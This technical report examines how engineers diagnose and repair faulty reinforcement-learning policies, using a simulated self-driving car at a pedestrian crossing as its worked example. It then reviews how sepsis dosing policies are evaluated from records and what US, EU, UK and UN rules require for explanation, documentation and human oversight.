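| Video from a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Predicted rewards for the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Sentence stating the next action | 28.7% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map (SARFA) | 22.5% | 24% | 3.23 |

People rated the sentence and the video almost equally, although the video was far more useful. Across all four explanations, they were confident or very confident in 54 per cent of their answers, but only 38 per cent of those answers were correct. After reading the sentence, people were very confident in 48 answers, of which 21 per cent were correct.

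The predicted rewards helped mainly with one goal, losing a life, which participants identified 50.5 per cent of the time. It was the only goal with negative rewards, and results for the other three were close to chance. The participants were not engineers, some found the instructions confusing, and the study had no comparison group without explanations. An engineer might interpret the predicted rewards better, but the study gives no reason to trust an engineer's confidence in that interpretation without testing it.

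*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) studied how people adjust their confidence while they investigate an agent. Its system, ASQ-IT, lets people search for clips that match a described situation. Six of its eight users adjusted their confidence justifiably, but confirmation bias also needlessly raised confidence in an incomplete answer. Three of the five people who instead watched a fixed selection of HIGHLIGHTS clips rejected the correct hypothesis in favour of a partial one. With so few people, the difference between the systems is uncertain.

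The studies of causal chains and reward bars found gains on some measures and none on others. The timing of a test can also affect whether it detects a gain. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) had people correct wrong demonstrations of a robot's behaviour and explain their reasoning. The results suggest that this helped them remember the policy for longer, a benefit that a test immediately after the lesson could miss.

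In a review of work from 2017 to 2025, Dorsch and Moll (2025) found that researchers rarely measure whether explanations improve people's decisions. For debugging, the most relevant measure would be whether engineers repair more faults, or repair them faster, with the explanation than without it.

### Choosing a repair

The right repair depends on the cause, and each kind can damage behaviour that used to be correct.

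| Repair | Cause it fits | What it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Change the reward | The bad action really does earn more | Behaviour on other roads, including through excessive caution |
| Add training situations | A wrong value estimate, or a shortcut that worked in training | Skills needed in situations that are now rarer in the data |
| Resume training from critical steps | Too little practice at decisive moments | Ordinary episodes, if too much training starts at those steps |
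| Edit an extracted tree | A fault in a few readable rules | Other situations that use those rules, and skills lost in copying |
| Block actions at run time | A known danger that developers can't yet train away | Progress, and behaviour in the unfamiliar states that follow a block |

Filtering out harmful training records is also possible, but only if retraining has confirmed that the records matter.

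At the crossing, changing the reward could hide the fault. The network estimates the collision risk of continuing at 2.6 per cent instead of 5. If retraining left that error in place, raising the collision penalty from 100 to 120 would lower Q(continue) to 9.0 − 0.026 × 120 = 5.88. The car would then brake, because braking has a value of 6.0. But the risk estimate would still be wrong, and the higher penalty would affect decisions on every road. Too much caution can also cause problems. *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2026) describes the freezing-robot problem, in which a robot in a crowd stops because it rates most nearby actions as risky.

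Adding training situations fits the diagnosis better. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) compared robot arms trained with and without random changes to the scene. For one type of arm, saliency maps highlighted distracting objects when agents were trained without these changes, but mostly did not when agents were trained with them. However, when a distractor appeared, one agent whose map highlighted it lost less performance than another whose map did not. The engineer should therefore judge the repair by how the car behaves, not by whether its saliency map looks better.

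### Resuming training from critical steps

*RICE* gives a policy extra practice at the steps that seem to matter most. It first trains a simplified version of StateMask's mask network, which earns the normal reward plus a small bonus whenever it replaces the policy's action with a random one. The steps it leaves alone count as critical. Training then repeats these steps:

1. With a set probability, run the original policy for one episode, find its most critical state and reset the simulator to that state. Otherwise, start a normal episode.
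2. Let the policy that is being repaired act from there, with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states.
3. Update that policy with PPO.

The bonus comes from a second network that learns to predict the output of a fixed random network f. Its prediction f̂ is usually poor in states it has rarely seen, so the reward becomes

$$R' = R + \lambda\,\big\lVert f(s_{t+1}) - \hat f(s_{t+1})\big\rVert^2$$

The researchers tested the method on eight tasks, including a simulated driving task in which the original policy had an average reward of 10.30.

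| Further training in the driving task | Average reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 13.37 | 3.10 |
| Only from critical steps | 7.62 | 1.77 |
| RICE with randomly chosen steps | 11.72 | 1.77 |
| RICE with critical steps | 17.03 | 1.65 |

Starting every episode at a critical step made the policy worse, which the researchers attribute to overfitting. Training worked best when a quarter or half of the episodes began at critical steps and the rest began normally. The random-step result suggests that the choice of steps mattered in this task. In a simulated hopping task, however, critical steps were only slightly better than random ones. They raised the reward from 3,559 to 3,664, while random steps raised it to 3,649.

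RICE could miss the mistake at the crossing. Its mask training assumes that, on average, a random action is never better than the policy's own. At step 40, the car's action, continuing, earns 4.0 and braking earns 6.0, so choosing between them at random would earn 5.0 on average. Replacing the car's action there would raise the reward, so the mask would mark the step as unimportant. An engineer using RICE for this fault would have to supply step 40 from the rollouts instead.

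The method also needs a simulator that can restart from any chosen state, and it works poorly if the original policy rarely reaches useful states. A higher average reward doesn't prove that a particular failure is fixed, so the engineer still has to test the crossing.

### Editing a tree or blocking an action

*MSVIPER* (Roth, Liang and colleagues, 2022) repairs robot navigation policies without retraining them. It extends VIPER by copying a network's behaviour from several environments into one decision tree. A program then searches the tree for leaves that could cause a known fault. To fix freezing, it finds leaves that stop the robot when the obstacles around it are stationary, and changes the action to a turn.

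| Fault | Nodes in the tree | Nodes changed or added | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing indoors | 319 | 12 | 100% of trials | 5% |
| Swinging left and right indoors | 1,429 | 11 | 96% | 6% |
| Vibration outdoors (a measure of roll and pitch) | 17 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.48 |

The indoor results are large, but Roth and colleagues chose trees that had these faults, and not every tree they extracted froze. Some of the faults that editing removed may therefore have come from copying the network. Copying can also make a policy less capable. When a robot had to find and follow a person, the network's reward was 0.464 per step and the tree's was only 0.19. The method requires a fixed set of actions and numerical inputs, so it wouldn't work directly on the crossing car's camera images.

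A leaf can cover many situations, and editing it changes the action in all of them. Turning may free a robot that faces a stationary box but, in another situation, bring it closer to someone walking past. After the edit, the engineer has to count collisions as well as freezes.

A shield blocks an action without changing the policy, which makes it useful while developers prepare a repair. It can also hide the fault, because the failures disappear from the logs unless the shield records every block. After each block, the policy continues from a state its own choice would not have produced, so developers should test what it does next.

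### Repairing the crossing car

In the crossing case, the engineer adds training scenes in which the lead vehicle drives on equally often whether or not someone is at the kerb, so its behaviour no longer predicts a clear crossing.

The engineer then runs the old and new policies on 200 crossings that neither policy met in training. The old one has 10 collisions and the new one has none. A difference this large is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.002 on Fisher's test), but zero collisions in 200 runs doesn't mean zero risk. If the true collision rate is p, the chance of 200 runs without a collision is (1 − p)²⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when

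$$p \approx \frac{3}{200} = 1.5\%$$

The rule of three gives a one-sided 95 per cent upper bound of about 1.5 per cent on the collision rate. The engineer would need about 3,000 crossings without a collision to lower the bound to 0.1 per cent. The bound applies only to crossings like those in the test.

Fewer collisions don't prove that the diagnosis was right, since the car may have become more cautious everywhere. If the diagnosis was right, the network's collision term for continuing at step 40 should now be close to the measured −5.0, and deleting the lead vehicle should no longer change the decision. The engineer should also retrain another copy on the same amount of extra ordinary driving. If its collisions fall just as much, the new kind of scene wasn't what repaired the car.

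### Checking behaviour that used to be correct

Regression tests check whether a repair has broken anything that worked before. They are especially important after retraining because, as *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, small changes in the starting weights or the order of the data can produce policies that perform very differently. In Nautiyal's experiment with a planted word, three runs that differed only in their random seed produced the word in 100, 40 and 70 per cent of 20 test prompts.

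| Regression test for the repaired car | Fault it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Replay the original failure from step 40 with the same seed and with new ones | The repair works only in slightly different scenes |
| Pedestrian at the kerb, with the lead vehicle stopping, driving on or absent | The car still follows the lead vehicle, or now ignores the pedestrian when there is none |
| Empty crossing, with and without a lead vehicle | The car stops needlessly |
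| Lead vehicle brakes suddenly away from a crossing | The car has stopped paying attention to the vehicle ahead |
| Another car close behind at the crossing | Harder braking causes rear-end collisions |
| Pedestrians in dark clothing, at night or partly hidden | The repair works only for easily visible people |
| Motorways, junctions and car parks from the old test set | Retraining has damaged unrelated skills |

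Rachum and colleagues cite a real counterpart to the test with a car behind, in which robotaxis learned to brake unnecessarily hard near cyclists, increasing the risk of rear-end collisions. The engineer can also compare the share of the 500 stored kerbside scenes in which each version brakes. For a greedy policy, this share has no sampling noise, so any difference between versions is a real change on those scenes.

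Averages can hide new faults. If the old car handled 980 of 1,000 ordinary scenes and the new one handles 985, the change may have fixed 15 failures and introduced 10 new ones. The engineer should examine those 10 individually.

It also helps to train several repaired versions and reject those that fail. In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) used formal verification to select among candidate policies for a robot. This method checks a network mathematically instead of by sampling runs. Experiments on the real robot confirmed that the policies flagged by verification were flawed. If the engineer uses the 200 crossings to choose between versions, the chosen version may have done well partly by luck, and the 1.5 per cent bound no longer holds. That version then needs to be tested on a fresh set of crossings.

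## What healthcare regulators require

The engineer could test the repaired car at 200 simulated crossings, but developers of a drug-dosing policy have no simulated patient they can trust as much. They also can't let an unproven policy try doses on real patients, so they mostly train and evaluate it on records of what doctors did.

Regulators impose three kinds of duty on such software, and a manufacturer can meet one while failing the others. Discussions of "explainability" often mix them up. The first duty is to explain an individual decision to the patient it affected. The second is to document the system's data, performance and limits, mainly for regulators and hospitals. The third is to enable oversight, so that the doctor at the bedside can notice a bad recommendation and overrule it.

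### The AI Clinician and its critics

In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs, and blood pressure often falls. Doctors treat this with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, but they disagree widely about doses. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented a reinforcement learning agent that recommends a dose of each. The agent learned from the records of 17,083 intensive care patients, using 750 patient states, four-hour time steps and a reward based on survival after 90 days. It stores its values in a table rather than a neural network, but a deep policy trained on the same records would be no easier to evaluate.

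The researchers estimated that the AI Clinician's recommendations were worth more than the treatment doctors had given. Jeter, Josef and colleagues disputed this in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). In their own version of the evaluation, a policy of never giving any drug usually scored better than the doctors. According to *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024), they also suggested that this kind of training may favour dangerous treatments for severely ill patients, because the usual treatments consistently earn low rewards in such patients, while a rare treatment can look excellent because a few people happened to survive it.

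In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that the no-drug policy scored well only because the evaluation method discards everyone who received a drug, which leaves the healthiest patients. They argued that the AI Clinician's score can't have the same cause, because the system recommends more vasopressor on average than doctors gave. On rare treatments, they reported that more than 5 per cent of doctors had chosen the recommended option in 513 of the 750 states, which leaves 237 states where 5 per cent or fewer had.

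The reply answers the simplest version of the objection but also confirms that this method can rank an absurd policy above doctors. Komorowski and colleagues themselves called the system "nowhere near ready as a medical device".

### Why records can't show the effect of an untried dose

Off-policy evaluation estimates the return of one policy from data that another policy produced, in this case the doctors' behaviour. A patient's record contains the outcome of the dose the patient received, but not of any other dose.

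Importance sampling deals with this by giving more weight to patients whose treatment happened to match the new policy. If π_e is the policy under evaluation, π_b the estimated probability that doctors chose each action, and G_i the return of patient i, then

$$w_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad \hat V = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights. Suppose the policy recommends a high dose at each of two decisions, and doctors choose it 20 per cent of the time. A patient who received a high dose both times has a weight of 1 / (0.2 × 0.2) = 25. A patient who received a low dose even once has a weight of zero.

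Few patients receive treatment that matches the policy throughout a long stay. If doctors agree with the policy half the time at each of ten decisions, only 1 patient in 1,024 matches throughout, or about 4 in a group of 3,855. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* reports an effective sample size of a few dozen for an actual sepsis policy evaluated on 3,855 patients. It concludes that records are most reliable for refining existing practice, because a policy close to what doctors already do matches more patients.

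If doctors never gave a certain dose to a certain kind of patient, no weighting of their records can show what that dose would have done. Suppose half of all patients are mildly ill and 96 per cent of them survive, while the other half are severely ill, always receive drugs, and survive 60 per cent of the time. The overall survival rate under the doctors' care is 78 per cent. A policy of never giving drugs matches what the doctors did only for some of the mildly ill patients, so its estimated survival rate is 96 per cent, although nobody knows what would happen to severely ill patients without drugs.

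Records also leave out some of the reasons for a doctor's choice, a problem known as confounding. If doctors tend to withhold a drug from patients they consider beyond help, the drug will appear to save lives even if it does nothing.

A model can perform well on average but poorly where help matters most. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, evaluated a model on 6,928 patients. The model ranks 12 treatments by predicted risk of death, so it isn't a reinforcement learning policy, but they used the same evaluation method. Overall, it scored 2.97 points above the doctors (95 per cent confidence interval 1.22 to 4.61). For patients whose viable treatments varied widely, it scored 1.43 points below them. The confidence interval for that difference includes zero, so the model may not be worse than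 doctors in these cases, but the drop compared with other patients was statistically significant.

The policy itself may also depend on arbitrary choices. *Is deep reinforcement learning ready for practical applications in healthcare* analyzed a DQN variant for sepsis and found that changing the inputs, time-step length, reward function or random seed could significantly change the policy's recommendations.

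### Letting clinicians inspect influential records

Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, look for the individual recorded steps on which an estimate depends. They use fitted Q-evaluation, which learns Q-values for the new policy from the recorded steps instead of weighting whole patients. A step's influence is the percentage by which removing it changes the policy's estimated value. The program flags every step whose influence exceeds 5 per cent. If it flags none, the estimate at least doesn't depend heavily on any single step. If a flagged step leads to a condition in which no similar patient received the policy's next action, the records are not enough to evaluate the policy. In the remaining cases, a clinician judges whether the flagged steps are typical of real patients.

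The researchers tried this on the treatment of dangerously low blood pressure, using 6,863 steps from 346 intensive care stays. The policy recommended whatever doctors had done most often in the 50 most similar cases. The program flagged six steps. In one, which had an influence of 29 per cent, blood pressure dropped sharply but nobody treated the patient. An intensive care doctor saw that the patient was alert, with normal urine output and stable pressure before and after, and concluded that the reading was an error or a harmless dip. In another, the patient deteriorated but treatment appeared only at the next step, which the doctor attributed to a wrong time stamp. After the researchers corrected the two records, the program no longer flagged either step.

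This procedure is good at finding isolated errors, but it can't reveal a factor that is missing from every record, because the factor is still missing after any one step is removed. Gottesman and colleagues also warn that the influential records differ between evaluation methods, so checking one method doesn't validate another.

### Vasopressin timing in the OVISS study

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) examines a narrower decision, when to start vasopressin. Patients in septic shock usually receive norepinephrine first, and doctors may then add vasopressin as a second drug. Every hour for up to 120 hours, the policy recommends whether to start it.

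| Data | Patients | Hospitals | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of California, San Francisco | 3,608 | 5 | Training and testing |
| Same source | 628 | 5 | Internal validation |
| MIMIC-IV, Boston | 3,056 | 1 | External validation |
| eICU, across the US | 910 | 208 | External validation |
| University of Pittsburgh Medical Center | 6,251 | 18 | External validation |

In the external data, the policy would have started vasopressin in 87 per cent of patients, compared with 31 per cent for doctors. It would also have started it earlier (a median of 4 hours after the onset of shock instead of 5) and at a lower dose of norepinephrine (0.20 instead of 0.37 micrograms per kilogram per minute). The policy's reward, estimated by weighted importance sampling, was 31 points higher than the doctors' (interval 15 to 52). When a doctor's action matched the policy's, the adjusted odds of dying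 in hospital were 19 per cent lower (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91).

The association weakened and was no longer statistically significant under other reasonable settings, such as two-hour steps, equal weights for the parts of the reward, or a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99. Kalimouttou and colleagues also calculated that an unmeasured factor could explain the whole result if it were associated with both mortality and matching the policy by a ratio of about 1.46 each. The factors they couldn't measure included the source of the infection and when doctors brought it under control.

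Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC’S of AI*, also question the reward, which subtracts 20 points for a death and adds 1 for a reduction in norepinephrine. Twenty hourly reductions would therefore offset one death before discounting. Splitting the policy's Q-values by type of reward, as in the crossing case, would show how much survival contributes to a recommendation. Murray and colleagues also note that the simple rules used for comparison start vasopressin later than current guidelines suggest, and that randomised trials have found only low-certainty evidence that such drugs reduce deaths.

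The study used Shapley values to explain the policy, and identified time since the onset of shock, severity of organ failure, norepinephrine dose and blood lactate as the main influences on its recommendation. A doctor can check whether those inputs are sensible, but the explanation doesn't show that starting treatment earlier saves lives. Kalimouttou and colleagues call for randomised trials before anyone uses the policy at the bedside.

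### Whether explanations change prescriptions

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, tested the AI Clinician's recommendations on 86 intensive care doctors. Each doctor used a computer to prescribe fluid and vasopressor for 16 patients. Depending on the patient, they saw no advice, other doctors' doses, the AI's doses, or the AI's doses with a list of the most important inputs. The table shows how far the average prescription moved, in either direction, from the one without advice.

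| Information shown | Fluid (ml per hour) | Vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI's doses | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI's doses with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The AI's suggested doses influenced prescriptions, but adding an explanation made no substantial difference. Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were didn't correlate with how closely they followed the advice. The experiment tested only one simple kind of explanation. Because the cases had no agreed correct dose, it also doesn't show whether anyone prescribed better.

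Sivaraman and colleagues measured the quality of treatment choices. Five sepsis experts rated every possible treatment for six difficult cases, and 228 physicians then chose treatments with or without the model's advice.

| Advice shown | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if doctors had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
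| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three formats differed significantly from no advice, but a single recommendation led to better choices than a list of options to avoid, mainly because doctors often adjusted a poor recommendation to a better treatment close to it. Oversight can therefore work even when advice is poor, but this has to be measured. How often advice changes decisions is a weak measure of oversight on its own. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, physicians in a physical simulation changed their prescription in 46 per cent of trials after seeing the AI's suggestion, and some failed to stop unsafe recommendations.

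### When US law treats the software as a device

In the United States, a developer first has to establish whether the software is a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that supports clinical decisions. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it reads the exemption in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a final guidance. The current version, dated 29 January 2026 and transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), replaced one issued three weeks earlier. The guidance is not binding, but the four criteria come from the statute, and software must meet all of them to be exempt:

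1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory instruments or monitors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

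For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of the inputs, the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. The software should also show relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected input values. In one example in the guidance, a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails partly because the doctor can't find out which key variables influenced the recommendation.

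The FDA says software for critical, time-sensitive decisions doesn't meet this criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. It adds that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's suggestion. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the previous guidance placed this limit under the third criterion, and that the FDA still hasn't defined "time critical".

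A policy that doses drugs in septic shock would almost certainly count as a device. Its decisions are urgent, so it fails the fourth criterion, and it recommends a specific treatment, which usually fails the third. FDA says it won't enforce device rules on software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria. A policy that reads vital signs every hour, like the one in OVISS, would probably fail the first criterion too, since FDA treats hourly pulse and oxygen readings as a pattern. FDA's examples of exempt software include a tool that reads a hospital patient's daily blood results and suggests several options for intravenous fluids, provided the doctor can review the basis for them.

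A better explanation wouldn't exempt the sepsis policy, because a doctor in an emergency still wouldn't have time to study it. The FDA prefers several options to one, but Sivaraman and colleagues' experiment gives little support for this preference. Doctors made optimal choices somewhat more often with a single recommendation, although the difference was not statistically significant.

### The device route in the United States

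A device manufacturer has to show FDA that the device is safe and effective for its intended use. A new kind of dosing software would probably need premarket approval or De Novo classification, a route for new types of device, because the common 510(k) route requires a similar device already on the market. Three documents describe what FDA looks for in devices that use machine learning.

| Document | Status | What it covers |
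|---|---|---|
| Transparency principles, issued with the Canadian and UK regulators | Non-binding principles, June 2024 | Telling users about intended use, development, performance and, when available, the model's logic |
| Lifecycle guidance for AI-enabled devices | Published as a draft in January 2025 | What to submit about data, model design, validation, user interface and monitoring after release |
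| Guidance on predetermined change control plans | Final, December 2024; reissued August 2025 | How to get planned changes authorised in advance |

*FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is among FDA's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027, so a manufacturer should check for a final lifecycle guidance before relying on the draft.

None of the three documents requires a particular explanation method. They mostly concern documentation, though the transparency principles also ask developers to consider what a user needs to know at each point in their work.

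A change control plan is particularly important for a reinforcement learning policy because retraining can alter its behaviour in patients unlike those in the new data. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. For a sepsis policy, the plan could allow retraining on recent records only if the new version passes fixed tests on severely ill patients and never exceeds a maximum dose. A change of purpose, such as from recommending vasopressin to dosing it automatically, would normally need a new submission.

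In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which may include devices whose policy writes out its reasons (FDA, 2026). The FDA asked for comments on how to assess these devices before and after release, but the paper creates no new duties.

### The EU's AI Act and device rules

The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to high-risk systems. A medical device that is an AI system, or contains AI as a safety component, counts as high-risk if the Medical Device Regulation requires an outside body to assess it. Software that informs treatment decisions generally needs such an assessment. Annex III of the act lists other high-risk uses, including emergency patient triage and decisions about eligibility for public healthcare.

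Article 13 mainly requires documentation. The system must be transparent enough for the hospital to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Its instructions must state its purpose, accuracy, known risks and limits, and, where applicable, its technical means of providing information that helps explain an output. Article 13 doesn't require an explanation of every dose to a patient.

Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard a recommendation, and stop the system. A heat map or list of inputs may help, but Nagendran and colleagues' results suggest that providing one is poor evidence that doctors can oversee the system.

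Article 86 gives individuals a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk system from Annex III and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Critical infrastructure systems are exempt, and the right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. Article 86 covers an emergency triage system but not a sepsis policy that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

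The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments from 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Articles 13 and 14 would therefore apply to the sepsis policy from August 2028. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to the part of the act that covers cars and aircraft, where most of these requirements don't apply directly.

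The Medical Device Regulation applies regardless of those dates. It classifies software by the harm a wrong decision could cause, and the highest class, III, covers decisions that could lead to death or irreversible harm. A policy for septic shock would probably be in class III. With limited exceptions, manufacturers of class III devices must carry out a clinical investigation, so off-policy evaluation alone is unlikely to be enough. The regulation also requires risk management, technical documentation and monitoring after release, but gives patients no general right to an explanation of a recommendation.

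### The right to information about an automated decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In case C-203/22, a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data.

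Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step of the calculation satisfies this duty. The court suggested that it could be enough to explain how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation. For the sepsis policy, an example would be that the software would not have recommended vasopressin if the patient's lactate had been 2 instead of 4. The developer should run the policy on the changed data to confirm this, because the court asked for the principles "actually applied". Even a correct counterfactual wouldn't show that the patient would have fared better on another treatment.

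A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests.

The right mainly concerns decisions made solely by automated means, with legal or similarly significant effects. If a doctor seriously considers a recommendation and can reject it, the doctor makes the decision, so the duty to explain may not arise. But in an earlier credit case, C-634/21, the same court treated a score as an automated decision because the lender relied heavily on it. A hospital whose doctors accept nearly every recommended dose without review could face a similar argument. The quality of oversight therefore also affects which duty to explain applies.

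### The United Kingdom

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. In Great Britain, a sepsis policy would come under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces. The MHRA co-wrote the transparency principles, but they aren't binding there either. UK data protection law also gives people a right to information about automated decisions, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if no person is meaningfully involved. UK courts may consider the ruling in C-203/22 but don't have to follow it. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that British and American regulators are working on frameworks better suited to generative AI.

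### Evidence for each duty

None of these rules sets a minimum fidelity score for an explanation. The manufacturer has to choose suitable evidence and defend it, and the table lists evidence that could suit a treatment policy.

| Rule | Kind of duty | Evidence that could meet it |
|---|---|---|
| FDA's fourth criterion, for exempt software only | Enable oversight | Plain account of inputs, method and validation; key variables and missing data for each patient; tests of whether doctors can review the basis in the time they have |
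| FDA device submission | Document the system | Results by severity and patient group; off-policy estimates with effective sample sizes and reviewed influential records; clinical evidence suited to the risk |
| FDA change control plan | Document planned changes | Permitted changes, fixed pass marks, and regression tests on severely ill patients |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Document the system | Clinical investigation, risk analysis and monitoring after release |
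| AI Act, Article 13 | Document the system | Instructions stating accuracy, limits, unsuitable patients and how to interpret an output |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Enable oversight | Simulated shifts that measure how often doctors reject planted unsafe doses, with a working override |
| AI Act, Article 86, for Annex III uses | Explain one decision | Record of the system's output, its role, the person who decided and the main reasons |
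| GDPR, as read in C-203/22 | Explain one decision | Plain account of how the patient's data led to the result, with counterfactuals confirmed by running the policy |

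## What transport regulators require

A doctor can reject a dose that a policy recommends, but a fully automated car may have nobody watching when its policy decides whether to brake. Road regulators therefore focus on evidence that the car is safe before people use it, and on records of what it does in traffic. They don't require manufacturers to explain a network's individual decisions, though aviation guidance comes closer to requiring such explanations.

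### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries without such approval, including the United States. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), each country that signed the underlying agreement is expected to start bringing all or part of a global regulation into its own law, or to tell the forum why it can't.

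Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* said it was expected to take effect in about a month, but a formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the countries object.

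The rules require an automated car to be free of unreasonable risk and to drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) lists five duties for manufacturers. The last column applies these duties to the crossing case.

| Duty | What the manufacturer has to do | At the crossing |
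|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Run audited processes for managing risk, from development to use on the road | Decide who investigates a collision and who approves the retrained network |
| Credible testing | Show that simulations, track tests and road tests can be relied on | Compare the simulated brakes and pedestrians with real ones |
| Safety case | Submit claims about safety, with arguments and evidence for them | Claim that the car gives way to pedestrians even when the vehicle ahead doesn't |
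| Monitoring in service | Report critical and significant occurrences | Report the collision and look for similar ones |
| Data storage system | Equip the car to record safety-relevant data | Keep the images and events from around the collision |

Japan's representative told the forum in March 2026 that the drafts relied more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. Manufacturers therefore have some freedom to choose their evidence, but authorities can challenge it. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that authorities may require demonstrations, audits or more tests.

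The engineer's test of the repaired car would be weak evidence in a safety case. Its upper bound of 1.5 per cent still allows one collision in about 67 crossings, which is more often than any careful driver hits pedestrians. Lowering the bound to one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 crossings without a collision. The manufacturer would also have to show that the simulated pedestrians behave enough like real ones for the result to count.

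Monitoring can reveal problems that these tests miss, but only if it measures the right things. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the European Commission tested possible warning signs on data from 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, and time to collision scored 0.832, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the crossing car could keep a normal distance while following another vehicle past a pedestrian, so even distance, the better indicator, would miss its fault.

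### What the car has to record

The recorder works somewhat like an aircraft's black box. It stores the times of certain events throughout a journey, and more detailed data when something such as a collision triggers it.

| What the car records | When | What it can show about the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Activation and deactivation of the automated driving feature | Whenever it happens | Whether the policy or a person was driving |
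| Leaving the conditions the system was designed for | Whenever it happens | Whether the car should have been driving itself there |
| Fallback responses, such as stopping when the system can't continue | Whenever it happens | Whether the car detected a problem and reacted |
| Vehicle dynamics and sensor information | Around a triggering event | How fast the car was moving and when it braked |
| Visual images | From 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after | Whether the pedestrian and the lead vehicle were visible |

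Most of this list comes from GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* (DSSAD stands for data storage system for automated driving). The entry on images comes from an April 2026 correction to the draft regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* adds that investigators must be able to retrieve the data through an interface that follows a public standard.

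Seven seconds of images may not capture the decisive mistake. If the crossing car makes five decisions a second, the images cover the last 35 decisions before the trigger, so they include step 40 if the collision happens by step 75. If the car made the mistake earlier, for example when it chose its speed on the approach, the images would show only the consequences.

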